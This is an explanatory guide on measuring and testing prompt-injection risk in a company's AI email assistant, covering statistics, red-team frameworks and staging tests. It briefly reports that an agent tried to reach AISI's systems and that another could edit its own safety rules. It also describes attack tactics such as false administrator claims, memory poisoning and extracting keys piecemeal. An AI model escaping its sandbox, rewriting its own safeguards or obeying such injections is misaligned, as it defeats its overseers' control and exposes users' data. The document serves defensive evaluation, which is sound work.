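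### A different mix of channels

Suppose the vendor finds that injections reaching the assistant through different channels succeed at different rates, and the company knows how much of its traffic comes through each.

| Channel | Attack success rate | Share of tests | Share of the company's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5% | One third | 70% |
| Emails | 1% | One third | 29% |
| Tool descriptions | 10% | One third | 1% |
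| Weighted average | | 3.8% | 0.74% |

The vendor's overall rate of 3.8% reflects its decision to test each channel equally. With the company's traffic as weights, the average is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.29 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.74%. In general,

rate in use = Σ (success rate in channel c) × (share of attacks through channel c in use).

In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when researchers can adjust an experiment's result in this way to fit another population. In one example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, which has a different mix of ages. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, they can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles, weight it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, and add up the results.

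The adjustment has to use the right variable. In a variation on the example, the cities differ in how well people speak a language, which is related to age but doesn't change the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learned the language younger and the cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and weighting it by language skill would make it wrong.

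The company could make the same mistake with email length. Suppose injections succeeded more often in long test emails, but only because the long ones had attachments. If the company's emails are long because of legal disclaimers, adjusting for length would make its assistant look less secure than it is.

Even with the right variable, the formula needs a success rate for every channel, and for some channels nobody has one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory, where it can affect an unrelated session weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions. If the email assistant has a memory, the company has to test that channel itself or admit that its risk is unknown, because leaving the channel out of the sum assumes a success rate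 of zero.

The most serious problem is that the company used each channel's share of ordinary traffic, but the formula requires its share of *attacks*. Using traffic shares may be reasonable when an attacker leaves an injection on a public web page for any assistant to read. It is wrong for a targeted attacker, who will choose the channel with the 10% success rate if she can. Her chance of success is then more than 13 times the 0.74% the company calculated. If she tries each channel once and the attempts are independent, her chance is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11%.

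An attacker may not be able to choose freely among channels, since she can't write a tool description without control of an add-on. A stranger who can only send email is limited to a 1% success rate per attempt. The company should therefore work out which channels each kind of attacker can reach and use the highest success rate among those channels for that kind of attacker.

### Weighting by harm

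An average over different attacker goals has a similar weakness. CAISI's hijacking tests had an average success rate of 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often than average for some goals and far less often for others. Running a malicious script was easy and very damaging, since it could let the attacker launch many other attacks. Large-scale theft of files succeeded much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason.

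A company can combine the rates with its own estimates of harm:

expected loss = Σ (number of attempts at goal g) × (success rate for g) × (cost of one success).

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year at each of two goals. Attempts at the first goal succeed 50% of the time, and each success costs the company $20 in staff time, for an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Attempts at the second succeed 0.1% of the time, but each success costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. The average success rate is about 25%, and nearly all of it comes from the first goal. A vendor could roughly halve that average by halving the first goal's success rate, but this would save the company only $500 a year.

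The number of attempts is usually the least reliable part of this calculation, because companies rarely know how many people have tried to attack them. Writing down a guess is still better than leaving the number out, because the company can then see how much its decision depends on that guess.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The formula for an AI judge's expected score, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), also works in reverse. If evaluators know the shares of real successes (TPR) and of failures (FPR) that the judge counts as successes, they can solve for the true success rate α, which is unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution:

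α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the vendor's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, a score of 1% corresponds to a true rate of 0.005/0.895, or about 0.56%. If the judge produces no false positives but misses half of the real successes, the same score corresponds to a true rate of 2%. A score below the FPR gives a negative estimate of the true rate, which means the sample was too small or the evaluators have the judge's error rates wrong.

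At low success rates, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the FPR. Suppose the evaluators check the judge on 300 runs in which they know the attack failed, and it makes no mistakes. By the same calculation as for attacks, its FPR could still be as high as 1%, which would account for the vendor's entire score. Having people check every run that the judge counted as a success is usually easier. In a test with 10,000 runs and a score of 1%, they would read 100 records. They would also need to check a sample of the other runs, because each missed success in the sample could mean there are many more among the runs they didn't check.

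False positives inflate the measured attack success rate much more when each task is attempted repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successful, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 failed attempts on a task about 63% of the time. A vendor that allowed 100 attempts per task and counted any flagged attempt as a success would report that attacks succeeded on most tasks, even if they all failed.

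Evaluators also need the judge's error rates for each system separately. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues in which two equally vulnerable systems scored 60% and 46%, the judge must have had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. With these rates, the formula correctly gives 50% for both systems. With the average rates (83% and 23%), it would give 62% and 38%, widening the gap from 14 points to 23, even though the original gap was entirely due to the judge.

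*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes reasons why a judge's error rates may vary like this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless, so a talkative model will look worse than a terse one. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so a strong attack can get a low score.

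The third reason is that a defence may resemble the judge. Suppose the email assistant's filter and the vendor's judge are built on the same AI model. The filter will block the attacks that the judge would have detected, and the judge will also miss most of those that get through. The judge's TPR on the remaining attacks could be close to zero, and the assistant would get a nearly perfect score however often attacks really succeeded. No formula can fix this, so the evaluators need a different judge, such as a program that checks whether the assistant sent the file.

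### When two rates can be compared

Suppose one vendor reports an attack success rate of 1% and a rival reports 3%. If each ran 300 attacks, three succeeded against the first vendor's assistant and nine against the rival's. Even if the two assistants were equally secure, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

Larger tests would reduce random error, but Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with errors that remain however large the test is. They treat each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate accurately measures its underlying probability.

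They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% of those on the old drug were alive after three, the figures would not show that the new drug was better, even with a million patients, because they cover different periods. Comparing the success rate after one attempt with the rate after 392 is the same kind of mistake.

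To make the underlying probability clear, they recommend that evaluators state what counts as a success, which attacker goals the test is meant to represent, and the conditions, such as the attacker's access and resources. Evaluators also have to say how they combine several attempts into one result. Equally careful tests of two email assistants might still not give comparable results if one vendor counted any forwarded file as a success and the other counted only confidential ones.

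A published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods shows how much the number of attempts can matter. The researchers tried each method about 50 times per request, but tried the plain requests, without any jailbreak, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times at a high temperature on one of the safer models in the study, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model and most of the others below 60%. The two sets of figures come from different judges, so they aren't exactly comparable. But much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from trying 50 times.

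Measurements can be invalid even when the attacks are identical. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a judge that followed fixed rules put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. A buyer's choice between the two models would therefore have depended on which judge was used.

Buyers can easily find such differences in published figures. Schneier on Security reports that a single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeds 0.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for a single attempt on the same model by an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. A buyer who assumed that 0.5% and 7.03% were rates for two different products would conclude that one was 14 times as secure as the other.

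The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but they aren't always necessary. Suppose an attacker succeeded against one assistant on 1% of tasks with 100 attempts per task, and against another on 3% of the same tasks with one attempt per task. These rates measure different probabilities, but the attacker would have succeeded against the first assistant on no more than 1% of tasks with a single attempt, so the first assistant is more secure on those tasks. A buyer can use mismatched rates if she knows which assistant the mismatch favors.

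### Forecasting rare failures

A vendor may test an assistant on 1,000 messages and then sell it to companies that receive millions. A failure too rare to appear in the test could happen every day in use. If one message in 10,000 causes a failure, a test of 1,000 messages will miss it about 90% of the time. A company that receives 10,000 messages a day would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure each day.

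Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before anyone has seen one. Their method relies on the fact that a query which seems to fail may still succeed occasionally if someone repeats it. They call the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. Two queries might both have failed in a test with one attempt each, although one has a p of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. The method has four steps:

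1. Estimate p for each test query, by drawing many responses or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to find the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and convert it back into a probability.

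The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the relationship in the third step is close to a straight line for high scores.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 emails has a one in a million chance of making the assistant leak a file, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4, so the factor is two thirds. Without having seen a leak, the vendor could forecast that the worst of 10,000 emails would have a logarithm of −2.67, or a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance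 of about one in 60.

The company may care more about the chance of at least one failure across all its messages, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). This chance can be high even if no single message is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the results on up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

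Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were typically wrong by a factor of about 20 when based on 1,000 test queries. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to decide between two similar products.

In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked each response for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases in that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

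The forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the result sensitive to which queries are in the test. If one email in 50,000 uses a trick unlike anything else, a test of 1,000 emails will probably not include it, and the line will reflect only the more ordinary tricks. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would work for even larger numbers of queries but haven't shown it.

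The method therefore works better for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as an assistant mistaking a sentence in a newsletter for an instruction, or for mass-produced injections that change little from week to week. It can't predict what will happen when someone studies the assistant and writes an email tailored to it.

### False alarms

If the assistant's low attack success rate depends on a filter, the company also has to know how often the filter raises an alarm over harmless mail. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share b of messages are attacks, the chance that an alarm is real is

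(TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR now refer to the filter.

Suppose the company receives 100,000 messages a week, ten of which contain injections. If the filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will raise about ten real alarms and 1,000 false ones a week, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. If a vendor tested the same filter on equal numbers of malicious and harmless messages, 99% of the alarms would be real.

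Catching the remaining 1% of injections would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless mail. To make half of the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the FPR to about one in 10,000. Axelsson's own example was a computer system that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to intrusions. A third of the alarms would be false even if the detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000.

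False alarms can raise the attack success rate if staff get used to approving flagged messages without reading them, or if the company responds by making the filter less sensitive. The vendor's 1% then no longer applies, because it was measured with a stricter filter than the one in use. The problem is smaller if a false alarm causes little disruption, for example if the filter stops the assistant from acting on a message but leaves it in the inbox for a person to read.

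A company comparing two filters should therefore ask for both attack success rates at the same false alarm rate, one its staff can tolerate. It would need a lot of ordinary mail to check the vendor's answer. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly flags no more than one harmless message in 10,000, the company would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

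## How to test the system as deployed

Deployment-specific testing means testing the security of one organisation's system in the configuration and setting where it runs. The company with the email assistant would attack its own installation, with its own permissions and mail, to find out how far the vendor's 1% figure applies there. Banks and armed forces already test their computer systems this way, and most of their methods also suit AI systems.

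### Attacking a live bank

A conventional penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. The European Central Bank (ECB) promotes a broader test called TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), hired attackers try to reach a bank's most important services through its technology, procedures or staff. They work on the live systems, and the bank's security staff don't know about the test.

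The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes tests of this kind compulsory for some financial firms. Banks that the ECB classes as significant need one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow TIBER-EU closely. A test has four main stages:

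1. The bank lists its critical functions, such as payments, and the computer systems behind them. It also chooses flags, the specific targets that the attackers will try to reach.
2. An outside intelligence firm typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords or details that staff have posted online. The firm proposes scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. At most one may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet.
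3. The attackers, known as the red team, carry out the scenarios over at least 12 weeks.
4. The red team reports what it did, and the defenders, or blue team, report which steps they detected. The two teams replay the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the causes.

Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test while it runs. The Commission reasons that security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. A test of the email assistant could have the same problem. If the company announces that testers will send injections this week, employees will probably read the assistant's approval requests more carefully than normal.

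A real attacker can wait months for a lucky break, but the red team has a deadline. If the red team gets stuck, the control team may give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can test the later steps of the attack. The red team has to list any leg-ups in its report because they change what the result means.

Testers of the email assistant gain an advantage over an outside attacker when they put an injection straight into a mailbox, because it bypasses the company's spam filter. Suppose they place 200 injected emails this way and the assistant obeys 10 of them. They then send the same 200 from outside, and the filter lets 40 through. An outsider's success rate per email would be 20% × 5%, or 1%, only if the filter were equally likely to stop the injections that work and the ones that don't. The rate could be anywhere from zero, if the filter stops all 10 that work,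 to 5%, if it lets all 10 through. To measure it, the testers have to count how many of the emails sent from outside succeed.

A TIBER-EU test has no pass mark. The ECB wants the bank to learn about its strengths and weaknesses, and three scenarios would be a poor basis for passing a bank. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks and all three attacks failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be 63%.

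### Two stages in the US military

The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issues guidance on testing systems in realistic conditions. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018), a representative environment may include the people who operate, maintain and defend the system, its help desk, its user training and instructions, and the other systems it exchanges information with. Such an environment is much broader than a model and its harness. For the email assistant, it would include the advice employees received about approving messages and the help desk they would call if the assistant behaved oddly.

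The military tests have two stages. In the first, the Cooperative Vulnerability and Penetration Assessment, the testers work openly with the people who run the system. The aim is a comprehensive picture of the system's security in a fully operational setting, according to DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014). In the second, the Adversarial Assessment, the testers behave like real attackers, and the evaluators look at the effect on the military mission. Both stages still appear in OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), the US Navy's current instructions for testers.

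Testers who work openly can find more weaknesses in a given time, because they can read the settings and ask questions. But they can't find out whether the defenders would notice an attack, which is why the adversarial stage matters.

DOT&E also allows the cooperative stage to replace the attackers' reconnaissance when necessary. This saves time but assumes that real attackers could learn the same things. If the company's testers tailor an injection to the exact rules of its spam filter, they should record this and check whether an outsider could have learned those rules.

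### Testing AI for the Air Force

A committee of the US National Academies considered how the Air Force should test systems that contain AI. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), it found that existing research on attacking AI covered attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, which attackers are unlikely to get if the Air Force protects its systems in the usual ways. The committee also judged that the benchmark datasets in this research were inadequate for simulating attacks in operation, and that defences trained on known attacks don't work against new ones. It added that researchers poorly understood how attacks affect people and AI working together.

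The committee didn't conclude that attacks on AI are harmless. Some attacks developed on models that the attacker can inspect also work on other models, and others work by altering what a sensor detects. The committee's findings are expert judgments from 2023, not experimental results, and the finding about access matters little for prompt injection.

The committee's most useful suggestion for the company is to make the model fail on purpose and check whether the software that monitors it detects the failure. The committee recommends this because nobody can test every possible trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off later.

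The company could do something similar by temporarily replacing the assistant's model with a script that always tries to forward a confidential file. If the approval rule and the checks on outgoing mail stop the script every time, an injection that fools the real model is unlikely to get the file out by the same route. The model might still leak the file in a way the script didn't try, such as by copying its contents into an ordinary reply.

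### A procedure for the email assistant

Few companies need a 12-week covert attack on an email assistant, and even the Commission wants to restrict such tests to financial firms that justify the risk and complexity. But a company can use the same ideas on a smaller scale:

1. Record the exact configuration and the assumptions behind any results taken from the vendor.
2. Choose attackers and goals from evidence about who might attack the company.
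3. Build a staging copy, a separate installation that resembles the live one as closely as possible.
4. Attack the copy adaptively, within a stated budget.
5. Try selected attack paths on the live assistant with harmless injections.
6. Measure how quickly staff detect and contain successful attacks, and how well they recover.
7. Turn real incidents into new tests.

Each of the gaps between a laboratory result and the company's own risk needs a different test.

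| Gap | Test | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the vendor's attacks and some new ones on the exact model version in use | Whether the vendor's rate holds for this model |
| Harness | Repeat the attacks with each filter and permission check on and off, then replace the model with a misbehaving script | What each protection stops, and what gets out when the model fails |
| Attacker | Run adaptive attacks based on likely attackers, with a stated budget | Which goals attackers can reach, and how much effort it takes |
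| Environment | Send the same harmless injections to the staging copy and the live assistant | Whether results from the copy apply to the live system |
| Arithmetic | Count real messages, false alarms and known attack attempts, and time the response to successful attacks | An estimate of the yearly loss, with a range |

### Configuration and assumptions

The record should cover the model's version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the filters and their settings, any add-ons, and whether the assistant has memory. The testers should also try the assistant to find out what it can do. People who test agents for clients report on Mondaq that an agent can often do more than its developers intended, for example because a feature added for convenience lets it run any command.

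Next to each result from the vendor, the company should write down the conditions under which that result applies. The 1% figure might apply only if the injection filter is on its strictest setting, outsiders can't write tool descriptions, and the assistant asks before sending mail outside the company. An administrator can check the filter setting in a minute. Finding out who can write tool descriptions may take a review of every add-on, and only a test can show whether the approval rule works for every way of sending mail. The company should mark any condition it can't check as unknown.

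### Attackers and goals

A small company can't commission a month of threat intelligence, but it can start with its own records of fraud attempts, reports from its industry and a search for web addresses that resemble its own. It can also avoid concentrating on one kind of harm by following the DORA rules, under which the intelligence report must include at least one scenario that threatens the confidentiality of information, one that threatens its integrity, and one that threatens the availability of a service.

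A competitor might try to get a confidential price list from the email assistant. A fraudster might get the assistant to put the wrong bank details in a message to a customer, which would damage integrity. Someone with a grudge might try to stop the assistant from handling mail at all. The company could add one scenario about a future threat, such as an injection that spreads from one assistant to another by email. The testers on Mondaq got an agent to write such a message as a proof of concept.

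Each test should be described fully enough for someone else to repeat it. In GreyZone, Zhou and colleagues specify six things for every scenario: the application, its starting state, its security policy, the attacker's objective, what the attacker may do, and how to check the outcome. For the price list, the policy might be that no price leaves the company without approval. The attacker might be allowed to send ten emails and see only the assistant's replies. The outcome check would search all outgoing mail for prices from the list, in case the assistant sent them without attaching the file.

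### A staging copy

The copy should have the same model version, harness, filters and permissions as the live assistant. Its mailbox is harder to reproduce, because real mail contains private information and invented mail may be unrealistic. One compromise is to use a few volunteers' mailboxes, keep the copy inside the company and replace customers' names. Testers could still read messages from people who never agreed to take part, so the company needs legal advice before starting.

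GreyZone also shows how to avoid contaminating the results. Zhou and colleagues reset each application between runs and inspect the outcome through separate access that the attacker can't use. In their banking scenario, they record the list of transactions only after the attacker has finished preparing, so that they don't count the attacker's own transactions as the agent's.

The testers must also verify that the copy is isolated. They should try to send mail from it to an outside address, open a web page through each tool and reach the live mailbox, then check that every attempt fails. A configuration file that forbids these connections isn't enough evidence. An agent may look for a way out, as the model that tried to reach AISI's own systems did. If an email assistant is badly isolated, a test attack could cause it to email a real customer.

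### Attacks with a stated budget

The budget should specify how many people attack the copy and for how long, how many attempts any search program makes, and what the attackers know and see. A company might allow two testers ten days and a program 2,000 attempts, with full knowledge of the filters and access to the result of every attempt. The company would learn far more from a finding that the attackers extracted the price list in two of five scenarios, each time after more than 500 attempts, than from an attack success rate of 40%.

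A second round could give the attackers ten emails, no knowledge of the filters and no feedback. If they succeed in the first round and fail in the second, the company is relying on attackers not knowing its filters or not seeing whether their attacks work. That assumption may be reasonable for a stranger, but not for a former employee or someone with a copy of the assistant.

Testers should record failed deliveries and timeouts separately from attacks that the assistant resisted. Suppose 100 injections produce no successes, but 60 never reached the assistant because of an error in the test software. Only the other 40 tested its resistance, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate of injections that reach the assistant is about 7%, not the 3% that counting all 100 would give.

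Failed attacks can also be informative, and an evaluator who counts only successes would miss what they show. In GreyZone, the coding agent that kept its secret key still agreed to try the key on a server and report the response. The server rejected the key, and the attack program used the error as a reason to ask for the full request, which contained the key. The agent refused, but the exchange showed how a harmless answer can give an attacker a pretext for her next message.

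### Harmless injections in the live mailbox

However good the copy is, the company can't be sure it behaves like the live assistant without testing both. A planted injection might tell the assistant to send a fake price list to an outside address that the company controls. If the assistant obeys, the company can see what happened and loses nothing.

The request has to look realistic. An injection that asks the assistant to add a particular word to a draft would be even safer, but the test could overstate the danger, because the assistant might obey that request and still refuse to send out a file.

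Live tests are usually too small to confirm a low attack success rate. If the company plants 60 injections and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 5%. But 60 injections are enough to show that a test copy doesn't match the live system well. If the copy's spam filter let through 50 of the 60 emails and the live filter let through only 20, results from the copy would greatly overstate how many injections reach the assistant.

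Someone also has to find and delete every planted message after the test. Testers under DORA have to remove any malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. They also use kill switches to stop their tools from working outside the agreed systems and dates. The company could similarly close the outside address when its test ends.

### After an attack succeeds

Two assistants with the same attack success rate can expose a company to very different losses. Suppose an injection makes the assistant send a copy of every reply to an outsider, and the company sends 30 replies a day. The number of leaked messages is

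messages leaked = messages per day × (days to detect + days to contain).

If nobody notices for 20 days and the repair takes another day, the outsider gets 630 messages. If an alarm goes off within an hour and an administrator disconnects the assistant an hour later, the outsider gets two or three. Fast detection is less useful if the outsider wants only one file, because the damage is done as soon as the assistant sends it.

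DORA's reporting rules are a good model for measuring detection. For each step of the attack, the blue team has to list the actions it detected and the log entries that recorded them. In the email example, the steps might be the message arriving, the assistant reading it, the assistant searching for the price list, and a reply leaving the company. The company may find that its software raised an alarm at the search but nobody looked at it until the next morning. Changing who receives the alarm might help more than buying a better filter.

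A separate recovery test should check whether staff can disconnect the assistant without losing access to their mail, find every message it sent during the attack, and remove the injection from the mailbox and from any memory the assistant keeps. Testers can then ask the assistant about the same subject again to see whether the attack restarts.

After a DORA test, the red and blue teams try out ideas together, including scenarios that the red team couldn't complete. Real incidents can supply more ideas. When an employee reports a suspicious approval request, the company should keep the original email and a record of the configuration, and replay the email on the staging copy. It should then vary the email's wording and goal, because replaying it unchanged would show only whether that one attack still works.

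### What testers found in real agents

Companies that test agents have started to publish what they find. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of assessments by the chip maker's red team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most of those that the team encountered took instructions through a chat service. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it typically saw the same four failures:

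- People who should not have had access to the agent could give it instructions.
- The agent's tools let an attacker run any code she liked.
- Nothing limited the agent's connections to outside computers.
- The agent could read passwords and keys in plain text.

Many developers had tried to prevent misuse by instructing the model to avoid risky actions, and some had added a second model as a judge. The red team often got past these protections by claiming to be administrators or "debugging". A similar false claim of authority worked in GreyZone's group chat.

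NVIDIA also describes which protections slowed its testers down. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. Strict limits on outgoing connections forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which took longer and worked less reliably. Even with those limits, the testers could often persuade an agent to reveal passwords and keys in the chat, a little at a time.

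NVIDIA is describing its own assessments and makes one of the products it recommends for isolating agents. It doesn't say how many agents it tested or what share had each failure, so its account is good evidence that these weaknesses occur in real agents, but not of how common they are. The testers on Mondaq report some of the same problems, including exposed passwords and safety rules that exist only as instructions to the model. In one consumer product, the agent could edit the file that contained its own safety rules.

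These accounts suggest that before the company pays anyone to write injections, it can quickly check who can give the assistant instructions, whether the assistant can run code, where the assistant can send data and which passwords it can read. None of these checks depends on how well the model resists attacks.

### Tests with ordinary users

Red teams look for failures, but they don't show what happens when ordinary people use a system. NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme therefore has three levels. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes them as model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to study how people use it. NIST expects field testing to help show what people encounter, how often the system does good or harm, and to whom.

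*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Assessors annotated the conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) concludes that evaluators can combine the judgments of experts and testers from all three levels of testing to summarise how a system performs.

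This result shows that evaluators can combine the three levels, but not that a good score at one level predicts a good score at another. Even the field tests take place in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions", so they are closer to a staging copy with real people than to a live test. NIST also doesn't use ARIA to certify products, as GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out.

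The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day ARIA exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. According to The Decoder, the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. The total doesn't show how secure any one system was, but the details could have helped other testers.

The email company could run a field test by giving 20 employees the staging copy for a week. It would count how many approval requests each person received and how many they opened before approving. It would also plant a few harmless injections in the ordinary mail to see whether people stop the assistant when it asks to do something wrong. The employees would know they were in a trial, so the company should expect them to be more careful than usual.

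### Hazards and limits

A live test can cause the damage it is meant to prevent. The ECB warns that it can crash systems, interrupt services, and lose, alter or disclose data. It advises banks to check beforehand that they can restore their systems from backups. The control team can also halt the test at any time. Backups help less with an email assistant, because nobody can reliably recall a message after it leaves the company. Tests that could send real information to outsiders should therefore be run in the staging copy.

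A security team that doesn't know about the test might shut down an important service or call the police, so the control team has to be ready to step in. The vendor may also run the assistant on computers shared by many customers. The company can't authorize an attack on those computers, so it needs the vendor's written agreement on what the testers may touch.

These precautions make the simulated attackers less realistic. TIBER-EU contracts forbid testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, and the test plan must set ethical limits on deceiving them. A criminal might ignore all of these rules, so a red team's failure within them is weak evidence that a criminal would fail too.

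The results also apply to only one site. A second company with the same assistant may have different add-ons, a weaker spam filter or staff who approve everything. The two companies can share attacks and lessons, but neither should assume the other's success rate applies to it. Even within one company, the result depends on the skills of a few testers. Under DORA, an external red team needs at least three people, and a team of three will probably miss tricks that hundreds of people in a competition would find.

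The time this takes limits how often anyone can do it. Under the TIBER-EU and DORA timetables, a test can take about a year: six months of preparation, about four weeks of intelligence work, at least 12 weeks of attacks and up to 10 weeks for the teams to replay them. The ECB says three years between tests is the norm for banks.

The company can save money by starting with the cheapest tests. Reviewing permissions and replacing the model with a misbehaving script might take a few days. If the script leaks the price list without anyone noticing, the company can fix that weakness before hiring expert attackers.

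## When a change makes an old result unsafe to rely on

Suppose the company tested its email assistant thoroughly in March. By September, the vendor has switched to a newer model, an administrator has rewritten part of the prompt, and the sales team has connected the assistant to a folder where suppliers upload invoices. The March results are still correct for the version that was tested, but the company no longer uses that version.

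The company doesn't have to repeat every test, because most changes break only one or two of the assumptions behind a result.

| Change | Assumption it breaks | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The model in use is the one the testers attacked | Attack the old and new versions side by side, with old attacks and a short adaptive run |
| The company edits the prompt | Outside text reaches the model in the same form, with the same instructions around it | Send the same injections through both prompts, then adapt the ones that fail |
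| The company adds a tool or widens permissions | A fooled assistant can do only what the tested one could | Replace the model with a misbehaving script, then attack the goals that the change makes possible |
| The company connects a new data source | Outsiders can write only in the places tested | Find out who can write there, and plant adaptive injections in it |
| Attackers find a new technique | The testers used attacks as good as the current ones | Try the technique on the unchanged assistant, adapting it after each failure |

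### When the provider updates the model

An update can make a model more or less secure. Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injections better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection.

Anthropic adds that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. A customer without those safeguards could therefore have upgraded to a less secure system. VentureBeat reports that attacks in the browser succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 alone, with extended thinking on, and 0.5% of the time with safeguards. It also reports that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for a later model. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the share that succeed rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

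A version number may not identify the model. Schneier on Security quotes figures showing that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A vendor could switch from Sol to Luna and still truthfully say its assistant runs on GPT-5.6.

The most detailed comparison of versions is a jailbreak study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which used automated attacks to try to get three Anthropic models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply harmful. Across two kinds of attack, 5.76% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

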